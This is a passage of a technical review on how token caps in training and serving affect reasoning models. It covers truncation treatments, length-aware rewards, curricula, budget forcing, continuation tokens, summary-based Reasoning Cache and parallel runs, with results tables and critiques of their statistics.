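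Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated their Qwen3.5-4B training with an 8k cap, changing one thing each time. The starting model scored 9.2% on AIME with an 8k budget and 78.8% with 64k. The table shows the change in those scores, in percentage points, for each way of treating truncated attempts.

| Treatment of truncated attempts | Change at 8k | Change at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| Give zero reward (the standard run) | +41.3 | −22.3 |
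| Leave them out of the update (masking) | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Penalise attempts that come close to the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Force an answer and score it | −2.2 | −1.6 |

Each variant had a single training run, and most scores have a margin of error of about 10 points. The 3-point difference between masking and zero reward at 64k could easily be due to chance, but the 21-point difference between forced answers and zero reward probably isn't.

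With masking, training no longer discourages attempts that run past 8k tokens, but it doesn't reward them either, so the model still learned only from short successes. Before training, 79% of its attempts at the training questions ran past 8k, so every success that training could reinforce came from the other 21%.

The penalty comes from an algorithm called DAPO. It starts 512 tokens before the cap and takes a growing amount off the reward, up to 1 point. If the amount grows evenly, a correct attempt that ends 256 tokens before the cap earns 0.5 instead of 1. Training with the penalty made the model even briefer. Of all the reinforcement learning variants, it scored best at 2k and 4k tokens and worst at 64k.

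Training with forced answers applies budget forcing to truncated attempts and rewards correct answers. The trained model scored within 3 points of the starting model at every budget, so it avoided budget internalization, but mainly because training barely changed its scores. The researchers tested the model without forcing answers, which may have hidden what it learned. The starting model already scores 21.7% at 8k when forced to answer, so a developer who plans to force answers in deployment should check whether training raises that score.

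Another possible cause is that GRPO divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length. Training therefore reinforces each token in a correct 2,000-token attempt four times as strongly as one in a correct 8,000-token attempt, and it discourages long wrong attempts less per token. Dividing by the cap instead, as a variant called Dr.GRPO does, gave +39.3 points at 8k and −23.1 at 64k. The standard run's results were almost the same, so length normalisation isn't the cause here.

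### Easier questions and less drift

The standard run used DeepScaleR's competition problems, for which the starting model's median response was 19,056 tokens. When the researchers trained on GSM8K's school-level problems instead, with a median of 3,744 tokens, the model gained 11.6 points at 8k and lost only 6.8 at 64k. They attribute the smaller loss to less truncation, since only 24% of attempts at GSM8K exceeded the cap. But the model could already solve 92% of the GSM8K problems when given enough tokens, so it had less to learn from them. Training therefore probably changed the model less, which could also explain the smaller loss.

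A third dataset, Nemotron-RL-Math-v2, was so hard that 99% of attempts overran the length limit. Training on it gave +34.2 and −24.2, and the second figure is about the same loss as with DeepScaleR. This may be partly because the model has little to learn from at first when so many attempts are cut off. If attempts overran independently, only about 8% of groups of eight would contain at least one finished attempt.

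The developer can also use a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to limit how far training moves the model. The penalty grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of the starting model, and a weight $\beta$ sets its strength. The standard run had no KL penalty. A weight of 0.001 made little difference (+37.9 at 8k and −22.5 at 64k), while 0.01 reduced the gain at 8k by nearly half, to +23.2, and the loss at 64k by more than half, to −8.6.

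The scores at intermediate budgets make these two options look better than the endpoints suggest:

| AIME accuracy | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Standard run | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K questions | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |

Both options beat the starting model up to 32k and did worse only at 64k. For a developer who doesn't know which budgets users will choose, the stronger KL penalty looks like the best compromise, since it gained 23 points at both 8k and 16k. The differences at 32k and 64k are within the margin of error, though, so another seed could give different results. The study also doesn't show whether the two options would work better together.

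### Traces that end early and traces cut short

Zavidnyi and colleagues then dropped reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the model on its own correct attempts, in two runs with the same number of training steps. One run used attempts that had finished within 4k tokens without intervention. For the other, the researchers took attempts that ran past 4k tokens, cut them at 4,096, forced an answer, and kept the ones with a correct answer.

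Training on naturally short traces changed accuracy by −1.4 points at 8k and +4.3 at 64k. Training on cut traces raised it by 9.3 points at 8k but lowered it by 38.4 at 64k, the largest loss of any variant. So reinforcement learning isn't necessary for budget internalization, and short examples alone don't produce it. The closing marker in a naturally short trace comes after a finished piece of reasoning, while in a cut trace it comes after 4,096 tokens, whether or not the reasoning is finished.

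The researchers describe the two sets as differing only in whether the reasoning ended naturally. But the questions probably differed too, because attempts that finish within 4k tend to be on easier questions than longer ones. Fine-tuning one copy of the model on cut traces and another on the full versions of the same traces would be a cleaner comparison.

All these experiments suggest that the most important factor is which successful attempts the model learns from. No variant kept both the full gain at 8k and the starting model's accuracy at 64k. The researchers suggest training with several length limits, telling the model its limit, and keeping long successful attempts in the data. Other studies have tried versions of these ideas.

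### Raising the cap together with the difficulty

e3, the recipe by Setlur and colleagues, has three ingredients. The first is a model that is better at checking answers than at finding them, so that it can usefully guess, check and guess again, as in their $p^k$ model.

The second approach is to keep the updates that make wrong attempts less likely. The researchers compared ordinary GRPO with a version that learned only from successes. On Countdown and competition mathematics, the success-only version chose less varied tokens. It also stopped adding checks to its traces on Countdown, and more of its mathematics responses ended in repeated text. On hard mathematics problems, doubling the length limit at test time widened ordinary GRPO's lead over the success-only version. The most useful updates against wrong attempts come from attempts that finish with a wrong answer, so masking truncated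 attempts wouldn't remove them.

The third ingredient is a coupled curriculum, in which the questions get harder as the cap rises. In one experiment, the researchers trained models with an 8k cap on easy problems alone, on easy and medium problems, or on easy, medium and hard problems. The model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 with a 32k limit, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. Hard problems under a short cap mostly taught the model to commit to an answer early. Raising only the difficulty, with a long cap throughout, made training harder to optimise, and the early easy problems encouraged needlessly long traces.

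To choose the cap for each stage, the researchers use a rule of thumb. Let $J(B)$ be the current model's accuracy on the next set of questions with budget $B$, and let $B_0$ be a sensible minimum, such as the model's average response length. The cap is the smallest $B \ge B_0$ for which

$$J(2B) \le 1.2 \cdot J(B)$$

The training cap should be the shortest length at which doubling it would raise accuracy by no more than a fifth. On Countdown, the first stage used puzzles with three or four numbers and a 256-token cap. For the seven-number puzzles that followed, this rule set the cap at 1,024 tokens, which gave nearly the best accuracy at a test limit of 4,096.

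By this rule, the 8k cap in the budget internalization study was far too short. If its training questions behaved like AIME, doubling the budget from 8k would multiply the starting model's accuracy by 3.7, and doubling it from 16k would multiply accuracy by 1.9. Even a 32k cap would narrowly fail the rule, because doubling it would multiply accuracy by 1.205. The study's results therefore show what happens when a developer doesn't follow a rule like this one.

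Setlur and colleagues trained their final model, e3, from Qwen3-1.7B, using easy problems with an 8k-token cap and then medium and hard ones with a 16k cap. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Accuracy kept improving as the test limit was raised to 32k, twice the largest training cap. The first-stage model had also gained more than 10% when its limit went from 8k to 16k. Adding "Wait" two to eight times worked less well than letting the e3 model stop on its own.

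The researchers also argue that the model found new solutions instead of just reaching old ones more reliably, but the evidence for this is weaker. The chance of solving an AIME question at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 65.2% to 67.2%, a gain of less than one question out of 30.

e3 did beat its starting model, which the capped Qwen3.5-4B failed to do at large budgets. The curriculum may deserve the credit, but Qwen3-1.7B may also have had less to lose, since few small open models of its generation gained much past 16k. The researchers tested e3 only at 1.7 billion parameters and mainly on mathematics. They name repetition as the main obstacle to going further, because past a certain length the model tends to repeat earlier parts of its trace.

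### A cap longer than the validation score requires

Developers often choose a token cap by checking accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions. Xue and colleagues show how this can mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve polynomial equations, with caps from 128 to 4,096 tokens and three seeds per cap. They tested the trained models on new polynomial problems and on an unfamiliar task, evaluating arithmetic expressions with mixed operations.

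Accuracy on the polynomials peaked at a training cap of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, while accuracy on the arithmetic kept rising up to the longest cap. The pattern was the same when every model could write 4,096 tokens in the test, so the training cap caused it, not the test limit. The looped Transformers' accuracy levelled off at about two loops on familiar sequences and about 44 on unfamiliar ones.

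A possible reason appears in the training logs. With caps of 128 and 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then started to rise just as the responses suddenly got shorter. The model had learned to state the answer with little working. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, responses grew longer throughout training.

The paper's theory treats the model's answer as the sum of a structured part, which repeats a step $k$ times and works equally well on any input, and a shortcut that fits only familiar inputs. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on both parts. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the lowest error on familiar inputs that the structured part can reach alone, $\rho_k$ a limit on the penalty for that solution, and $\delta_k$ the lowest total of error and penalty that the shortcut can reach alone. Then

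$$\text{familiar error} \le \delta_k, \qquad C_1\,\epsilon_k \le \text{unfamiliar error} \le C_2\,(\epsilon_k + \rho_k)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A good shortcut makes the familiar error small straight away. The unfamiliar error can fall only once there are enough steps for the structured part to do the work.

In the paper's example, the correct procedure doubles a number, but each step can multiply it by at most 1.1, so doubling takes eight steps ($1.1^7 \approx 1.95$ and $1.1^8 \approx 2.14$). The shortcut memorises the training inputs, which keeps the error on familiar inputs below 0.006 for any number of steps. A developer who looked only at those inputs would therefore see no reason to allow more than one step. On unfamiliar inputs, the error is at least 0.81 with one step and at most 0.056 with eight.

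Extra steps can also rule out bad solutions. In the paper's gradient-descent example, a small network estimates the coefficients of a linear equation from data. Suppose the training data have a variance of 1 or 3 and the test data have a variance of 2. A network trained with two steps and one trained with four both fit the training data perfectly. But by the paper's formula, the two-step network's test error is 11% of the error from always answering zero, while the four-step network's is 0.4%.

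The first result depends on the penalty being larger for shortcuts than for the structured solution. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-looking shortcut could escape the penalty, in which case a longer cap might not help. The results cover unfamiliar types of problem but not lengths beyond the cap. Longer caps also take more computation and can make optimisation harder. A reasonable approach is to keep a validation set on a different topic and raise the cap until accuracy on that set stops improving.

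### Telling the model its budget

If a model learns one fixed length because training always has the same cap, stating the budget in each question might teach it to adjust its length to the budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training Qwen3.5-4B with a 4k-token cap and a sentence at the start of each trace stating that budget. They then tested the model with room for 64k tokens.

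| | Mean length without the sentence | Accuracy | Mean length with the sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3k | 76.1% | 23.4k | 76.1% |
| Trained with the sentence | 5.6k | 52.2% | 2.5k | 38.3% |

Removing the sentence brought back some of the lost accuracy, but the trained model was still 24 points below the starting model. This isn't very surprising, because every training question stated the same budget, so the model had no examples showing that a larger number allows a longer trace.

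Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, varied the number. They added an instruction to think for $N$ tokens to each question, with $N$ chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\lvert N - n\rvert$$

where $n$ is the length of the output. A correct answer that misses the target by 500 tokens earns 0.85, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. A second version treats $N$ as a maximum:

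$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(0.0003\,(N-n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

Under this reward scheme, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the token limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under, and 0.2 if it is 1,000 over. Because the reward falls gradually, training penalizes a small overrun less than a large one.

L1's average lengths came within about 3% of the target on mathematics but were 20–40% off on other subjects. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than budget forcing, which often cut the reasoning off in the middle. The exact-length version of L1 scored about 1% below the same model trained under a 4K limit without length targets, and the maximum-length version matched that model.

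The main tests used targets of 512 to 3,600 tokens, all within the trained range. They show that a model can learn to adjust its length within that range, but not what it does when a user asks for 10,000 tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model on a wider range. Its developers used L1's two rewards with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, training for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and 100 with the maximum-length reward. They used a few fixed budgets instead of random ones to speed up learning.

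A model that is given its budget only in the question has to keep track of how much it has used. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) have the software insert a special token after each eighth of the budget to show how much is left. They first fine-tuned DeepSeek's distilled 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on 41,000 examples containing these tokens. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that weighted a correct answer at 0.7 and format and length at 0.15 each. The length term penalizes overruns much more heavily than underruns. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, finishing 500 tokens over lowers the reward as much as finishing 2,000 under.

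Training lowered the budget in stages, from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, then mixed all four in a final stage. After the first stage, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished 47% of its MATH-500 responses within a 2,000-token budget. After the 2,000-token stage it finished 87%, but its accuracy with 10,000 tokens fell from 87.2% to 85.2%. The mixed stage raised accuracy to 87.4%, while the share finishing within 2,000 tokens fell to 80%. The accuracy changes amount to about ten questions out of 500, so they may be chance, but mixing the budgets at the end is a sensible precaution.

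The 10,000-token tests also give some evidence about budgets larger than those used in reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the trained model's accuracy rose from 25.6% at 6,000 tokens to 28.9% at 10,000, nearly the same as the original model's. So training with smaller budgets didn't reduce accuracy at 10,000. But this is only a weak test of extrapolation, because the fine-tuning data included traces of up to 10,000 tokens.

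### Preparing the model for interruptions

When software enforces the thinking budget, a model that hasn't been told the budget must still answer sensibly after the software cuts off its trace. NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models to do this by including a small share of shortened traces in their fine-tuning data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the developers also removed the trace entirely from 10% of examples so that users can turn thinking off.

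Training on shortened traces stops the model from making up for lost thinking with a longer answer. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* reports that it also fixed another problem, in which the model sometimes kept thinking after the software closed the trace and later wrote a second closing marker.

These examples closely resemble the cut traces that lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 38 points. An obvious difference is that every trace in that experiment was cut, compared with 3% in Nemotron 3 Nano. Nobody has established how large the share can get before accuracy at long budgets suffers, so a developer should test thinking budgets both above and below the model's usual length. Excluding the inserted closing marker from the tokens the model learns to predict may also help, because the model would then learn to answer after an interruption without learning to cut its own thinking short.

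NVIDIA cuts the reasoning short but keeps the original answer, so some examples will show a confident answer that the reasoning doesn't yet support, which could encourage guessing. The JetBrains researchers had the model answer from the shortened trace and kept only correct answers. This reduces the problem, but some of those answers may still be lucky guesses. Both methods only shorten traces, so they extend the trained range only to shorter lengths.

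### Rewarding progress within a trace

The methods so far mostly judge an attempt by its final answer and its length. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, also reward the model for getting closer to the answer along the way. They divide a trace into stretches at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". To value a partial trace, they close it at that point, force an answer several times, and record how often the answer is right. If $J_j$ is that share after $j$ stretches, the progress made by stretch $j$ is

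$$J_j - J_{j-1}$$

Suppose answers forced after three stretches of thinking are right 30% of the time, and those forced after four or five are right 50% of the time. The fourth stretch gets a reward of 0.2, the gain in accuracy, and the fifth gets none. Ordinary GRPO reinforces both stretches equally if the trace ends with a correct answer. The aim is a model that uses its tokens well at any budget because it never relies on having a certain number left.

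In the reinforcement learning version, the software stops a trace at a random point, samples some attempts that answer immediately and others that continue thinking, and compares their rewards. The researchers tested this on two 1.5-billion-parameter models with a 16k cap, about twice the average response length. Across five mathematics tests, the method raised average accuracy by 1.4 and 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 and 1.1 for ordinary GRPO. A simple length penalty, tried on one of the models, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

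The researchers also extended traces to 32k tokens by adding "Wait", and report that their method still had the lowest "normalized regret", which is the average gap between the model's accuracy and 100% over all budgets up to the limit. This average is a poor measure of extrapolation because it includes the small budgets. For example, a model that averages 40% accuracy up to 16k and 45% from 16k to 32k has a regret of 57.5%. A model that averages 30% and 50% has a higher regret, 60%, although it is more accurate beyond 16k and gains more from the extra tokens. A plot of accuracy against budget would be more informative.

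The main drawback is extra computation during training. A version that used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning involved sampling 20 answers for each partial trace.

### Comparing the options

The studies used different starting models, tests and budgets, so the methods can't be ranked by the figures below. Nearly all the evidence comes from small models and mathematics. Changes are in percentage points, and B means billion parameters.

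| Choice | Main evidence | Model size | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward at the cap | Zavidnyi and colleagues: +41.3 at 8k, −22.3 at 64k | 4B | Large loss at long budgets |
| Masking truncated attempts | Same study: +29.2, −19.1 | 4B | Similar loss, smaller gain |
| Penalty near the cap | Same study: +35.0, −28.8 | 4B | Largest loss among the reinforcement learning variants |
| Forced answers in training | Same study: −2.2, −1.6 | 4B | No gain in ordinary use |
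| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | Same study: +23.2, −8.6 | 4B | Nearly half of the gain at the cap |
| Easier questions | Same study: +11.6, −6.8 | 4B | Most of the gain at the cap |
| Coupled curriculum (e3) | Setlur and colleagues: AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8%, with gains up to twice the cap | 1.7B | Sorting questions by difficulty and tuning a cap for each stage |
| Longer cap | Xue and colleagues: unfamiliar problems still improving at 4,096 tokens | 1.5B | More computation, and sometimes harder optimisation |
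| Budget in the question (L1) | Aggarwal and Welleck: lengths within about 3% of the target on mathematics | 1.5B | About 1% of accuracy for exact lengths |
| Tokens showing the remaining budget | Wen and colleagues: 4.2 points more accurate on average than the original model on two mathematics tests | 1.5B and 7B | Several training stages and modified serving software |
| A small share of shortened traces | *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*: no second closing marker, no longer answers to compensate | 12B | Possible loss at long budgets if the share is too large |
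| Reward for progress | Qu and colleagues: +1.4 and +2.2 on average, compared with +0.5 and +1.1 for GRPO | 1.5B | Extra sampling during training |

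## Choosing budgets and decoding methods in deployment

Someone who can't retrain a model can still choose how long it thinks and what the software does when a trace runs too long. The easiest way to control length is to ask in the prompt for a certain number of thinking tokens, but models follow such requests only loosely. Verma gave two Qwen3 models a target length on GSM8K problems and counted the thinking tokens they used, averaging over five random seeds.

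| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

The requests had some effect. Asking for four times as many tokens made Qwen3-8B think 70% longer and the larger model 42% longer. But Qwen3-8B exceeded the 256-token target on 82.5% of problems, and at 1,024 it usually stopped well short. The larger model came within 6% of the 512-token target, most likely because it tends to spend about that much on these problems anyway. Anyone who tested only that target would have thought the model could follow a length request. The differences in accuracy are within the noise between seeds, so asking for more thinking didn't buy better answers on these easy problems.

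Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested three ways of using the prompt to control how long a model thinks. They used s1-32B, which they had fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model's average thinking length exceeded it at three of the five limits tested. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model wrote longer steps if it was allowed fewer of them, so the total length hardly changed. Asking for short or long thinking without giving a number could change the length, but they tried only one prompt of each kind.

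### Requests, effort settings and cut-offs

An effort setting is also just an input to the model, but training has linked it to longer or shorter traces. Such training can work well inside the trained range, where the L1 models' average lengths on mathematics came within about 3% of the target. Even so, the same effort level may produce a few hundred tokens on one question and many thousands on another.

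Only a cut-off guarantees a limit, because the serving software enforces it whatever the model does. Verma recommends a cut-off to anyone who needs to control costs. It works well with an effort setting, which changes the typical length, while the cut-off stops the few traces that run far longer than that.

The available controls depend on the provider. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* used effort levels for OpenAI's models and for xAI's Grok-3 mini, which had only two levels, and token budgets for Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 models.

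A cut-off needn't be abrupt. At about 95% of the budget, the software in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) starts making a line break or the closing marker more likely, and it inserts both if the model hasn't stopped when the budget runs out. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the model has about 400 tokens to stop at a natural point. NVIDIA's mechanism puts its grace period after the budget, so its traces can run up to 500 tokens over.

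### Budget forcing in s1 and in later tests

Budget forcing can cut a trace short or make the model continue when it would otherwise stop. On AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 50.0% without intervention and 56.7% with forced continuation, at an average of 7,320 thinking tokens. The gain is two questions out of 30. Accuracy had levelled off by the sixth continuation, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that continuing too often can send the model into a loop.

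The word the software adds made little difference on AIME. With two continuations, "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word gave 50.0%, a difference of one question. On MATH-500, continuing without a word lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2%.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that the rising accuracy curve in s1 comes mostly from cutting the model's thinking short. Accuracy rose with the token limit in all four models Wu tested this way, including two that had not been trained on long reasoning traces. A tight limit makes a model answer before it has finished reasoning, so raising the limit improves accuracy even if the model gains nothing from thinking longer than usual.

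Forced continuation gave inconsistent results in the same study. Accuracy for s1-32B rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth because its answer to a single problem kept changing. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.8% whether "Wait" was added zero, one or two times, and about 99% of its answers stayed the same after the first. For every model except s1-32B, however, Wu added "Wait" to the finished response and sent the whole conversation back to the model, which tests a follow-up message more than a continued trace.

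Prompting a model to keep thinking can work better on easier problems. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), accuracy on GSM8K stopped improving once the budget passed 1,024 tokens, but it kept rising when the software added a word typical of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Further thinking may catch a careless mistake on a school-level problem, but it rarely produces the missing idea needed to solve a competition problem.

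### Thinking that continues in the answer

Models sometimes keep thinking after the trace is closed. An early version of Nemotron Nano 2 compensated for short traces by writing longer answers. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they gave Qwen3-8B an empty, closed trace and began its answer with "Okay", the word that usually opens its traces.

On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the model scored 21.3% with thinking turned off, 55.3% with "Okay" added, and 71.6% with normal thinking. With "Okay", it wrote "wait" about half as often as in normal thinking and 43 times as often as with thinking off. The effect of "Okay" seems to come from the training data, because a model whose training traces began with "We need" responded to "We" instead.

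A thinking budget of zero limits the trace, but the model may still reason in its answer. To limit both, the software must cap the answer separately.

The effect can also be useful as an intermediate setting that uses few tokens. With a version of this prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 49.7% on LiveCodeBench using an average of 2,212 tokens. It scored 40.8% with 760 tokens when thinking was off and 65.9% with 9,931 tokens in normal thinking, so the prompt used far fewer tokens than normal thinking but lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

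Telling a model to stop reasoning is less reliable than closing its reasoning trace. Wu used the system prompt to demand an immediate answer, but the distilled 32-billion-parameter model kept reasoning, so Wu left that model out of the tests with shorter limits.

### A learned token for continuing

The ordinary word "Wait" happens to encourage a model to check its work. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) trained a token to replace it. They added the new token to the vocabulary of three distilled DeepSeek models, starting with a copy of the list of numbers that the network reads as input for "Wait". They then froze everything else and used reinforcement learning to adjust the copy to make the continued traces more successful.

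The table shows accuracy with a 9,216-token limit on thinking and up to three forced continuations.

| Distilled model | Test | No continuation | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama, 8B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
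| Llama, 8B | AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

The learned token clearly outperformed "Wait" on GSM8K but did not help the two Qwen-based models on AIME. Many AIME traces were probably already close to the limit at the point where they would first have ended, which would leave little room for a continuation.

Training also rewarded answers in the expected format, which can exaggerate the learned token's benefit. When the researchers scored the smallest model on GSM8K with only an automatic extraction rule, the token seemed to add 14.8 points. The gain fell to 5.6 points when a language model checked the answers that the rule couldn't read, so the other 9.2 points came from tidier formatting.

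Training used limits of 8,192 or 10,240 tokens, so the results show that a better prompt for continuing can help at familiar lengths, but not that it helps far beyond them. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

### Reasoning Cache

Another approach keeps each stretch of thinking at a familiar length and adds more stretches. *Reasoning Cache* does this with a loop of four steps:

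1. The model reads the question and the current summary, which is empty at first, and writes a reasoning trace of up to 16k tokens.
2. The model reads the question, the new trace and the old summary, and writes an updated summary of one or two paragraphs, with a limit of 2,048 tokens.
3. The software discards the trace.
4. The process repeats for a fixed number of turns, and the last trace supplies the final answer.

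If $x$ is the question, $z_t$ the trace in turn $t$, $s_t$ the summary and $\pi$ the model, then

$$z_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z_t, s_{t-1})$$

Twelve turns allow 192k tokens of thinking in total, but the model's context never holds more than one trace and one or two summaries. The method relies on it being easier for the model to improve on a summary of an earlier attempt than to solve the problem from scratch.

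Reasoning from summaries of earlier turns worked to some extent without special training. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to use the summaries better. In each training step, they ran three turns on a question, picked two of the summaries, and had the model write eight attempts from each. GRPO rewarded the attempts with correct answers. In a second stage, they stored old summaries and started new runs from them, which exposed the model to later turns without generating a long run each time. On AIME 2025, this second stage added 2.7 points at 16k tokens and 9.4 points at 192k.

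The next table compares the trained model with several alternatives. Runs with Reasoning Cache had 192k tokens on AIME and HMMT and 256k on the other two tests, which cover olympiad mathematics and science.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one 16k trace | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Starting model with Reasoning Cache | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
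| Ordinary reinforcement learning, then Reasoning Cache | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained for Reasoning Cache | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, one trace of up to 81k | 81.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 25.7% |

On HMMT, the trained model's accuracy rose from about 40% with 16k tokens to nearly 70% with 512k. Most of that gain came by 192k, and the last 320k tokens helped the model answer only about one more question out of 30 correctly. The untrained model also achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain up to 192k, so a developer can try the method before paying for training.

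A model that Alibaba had trained to write long traces still did better on AIME. The researchers note that AIME is more likely than the other three tests to have leaked into training data.

They also tried 'self-refinement', in which the model reads its entire previous response instead of a summary. The untrained model scored 50.0% on HMMT with this method, compared with 56.7% with summaries. They attribute the difference partly to unfamiliar context length and partly to distracting text in the old response. The experiment doesn't separate the two, so it is only modest evidence that unfamiliar length lowered the score.

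Short stretches also require less computation. Each new token attends to all the text before it, so the attention work for a trace grows roughly with the square of its length. Twelve traces of 16k tokens need about a twelfth of the attention work of one 192k trace. The total number of generated tokens is the same, so a customer who pays by the token saves nothing.

### What a summary can lose

Accuracy was lowest with very short summaries and highest with summaries of two or more paragraphs. Cutting the length of each stretch from 16k to 8k tokens made little difference to accuracy, although a fifth of the traces were then unfinished. At 4k, nearly half were unfinished and accuracy fell substantially, because the summaries recorded too little progress to build on.

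*Reasoning Cache* identifies search problems as a weakness, since the model has to keep track of what it has already tried. One example asks for distinct square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, with the smallest possible sum. According to the printed excerpt of the model's summary, "extensive trials" turned up only one valid set: 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784. The excerpt doesn't list the trials. The model evidently missed another valid set, 9, 81, 324 and 576. That set has a larger sum, 990 instead of 855, so missing it does no harm here. On a different problem, the model might rely on the summary in a later stretch of reasoning and never look for the missing case.

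Repeated rewriting adds to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite keeps an important fact with probability 0.98. A run of 512k tokens has 32 stretches and 31 rewrites between them, so the fact survives to the last stretch with probability $0.98^{31}$, or about 53%. This estimate is too low if the model can work the fact out again. In practice, the model most often used a summary by verifying its claims, and it rarely ignored the summary and started afresh.

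Some models are also poor at writing or using summaries. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which specialises in reasoning, sometimes ignored its summaries or left key details out of them. It still benefited from the method, but less than the model trained to follow general instructions.

### Carrying over the text itself

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) avoids the separate summary. The model thinks in chunks of fixed size. At the end of each chunk, the software deletes everything except the question and the last part of the text, and the model continues from there. Reinforcement learning over several chunks rewards the model for writing down, before each chunk ends, whatever it will need later. In the paper's main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model learned to think for up to 24,000 tokens in chunks of 8,000, and did at least as well as a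 copy trained on unbroken traces of 24,000.

This avoids the computation needed for summarising, but a result from early in a chunk is lost unless the model repeats it near the end. With Reasoning Cache, the model rereads the whole stretch before the software deletes it, so an early result can survive even if the model never repeated it. A developer whose model hasn't had either kind of training will probably find it easier to start with summaries, because any model that follows instructions well can write one.

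Software could also keep selected passages of the old trace word for word and delete the rest. This would suit the search problems that summaries handle badly. Suppose a model has ruled out 400 cases and recording each one takes ten tokens. The full list takes 4,000 tokens, which is twice the limit for a summary in Reasoning Cache but only a quarter of a 16k stretch. Choosing what to keep is difficult, because an observation that looks useless now may later prove essential. Keeping everything is also risky, as the self-refinement results show.

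### Several shorter runs

A user with a budget of 24,000 tokens can also split it between independent runs. Iacobacci and colleagues compared one long run with three 8,000-token runs followed by a majority vote, and with three 6,000-token runs that a fourth call merged into one answer. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests.

| Model | One run | Three runs and a vote | Three runs and a merged answer |
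|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.7% | 41.7% | 36.7% |

Merging looks promising for Qwen3-8B, but the evidence for its 13-point lead is limited to one set of runs on a few dozen questions. The comparison also disadvantages the single run. The researchers treated each budget as a minimum and added "Wait" until the model reached it, so the single run contained the most forced text.

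Three parallel runs of 8,000 tokens finish in about the time of one, and each stays at a length the model handles well. Voting requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, while merging also works for longer answers.

*Reasoning Cache* reports that on IMO-AnswerBench, one run of 256k tokens was significantly more accurate than a vote among 16 traces of 16k tokens, which use the same total, both before and after training. The paper also tests problems that the starting model had failed in all of 256 ordinary attempts. With Reasoning Cache and 256k tokens, at least one of 16 runs succeeded on 20% of these problems before training and on nearly 35% after it.

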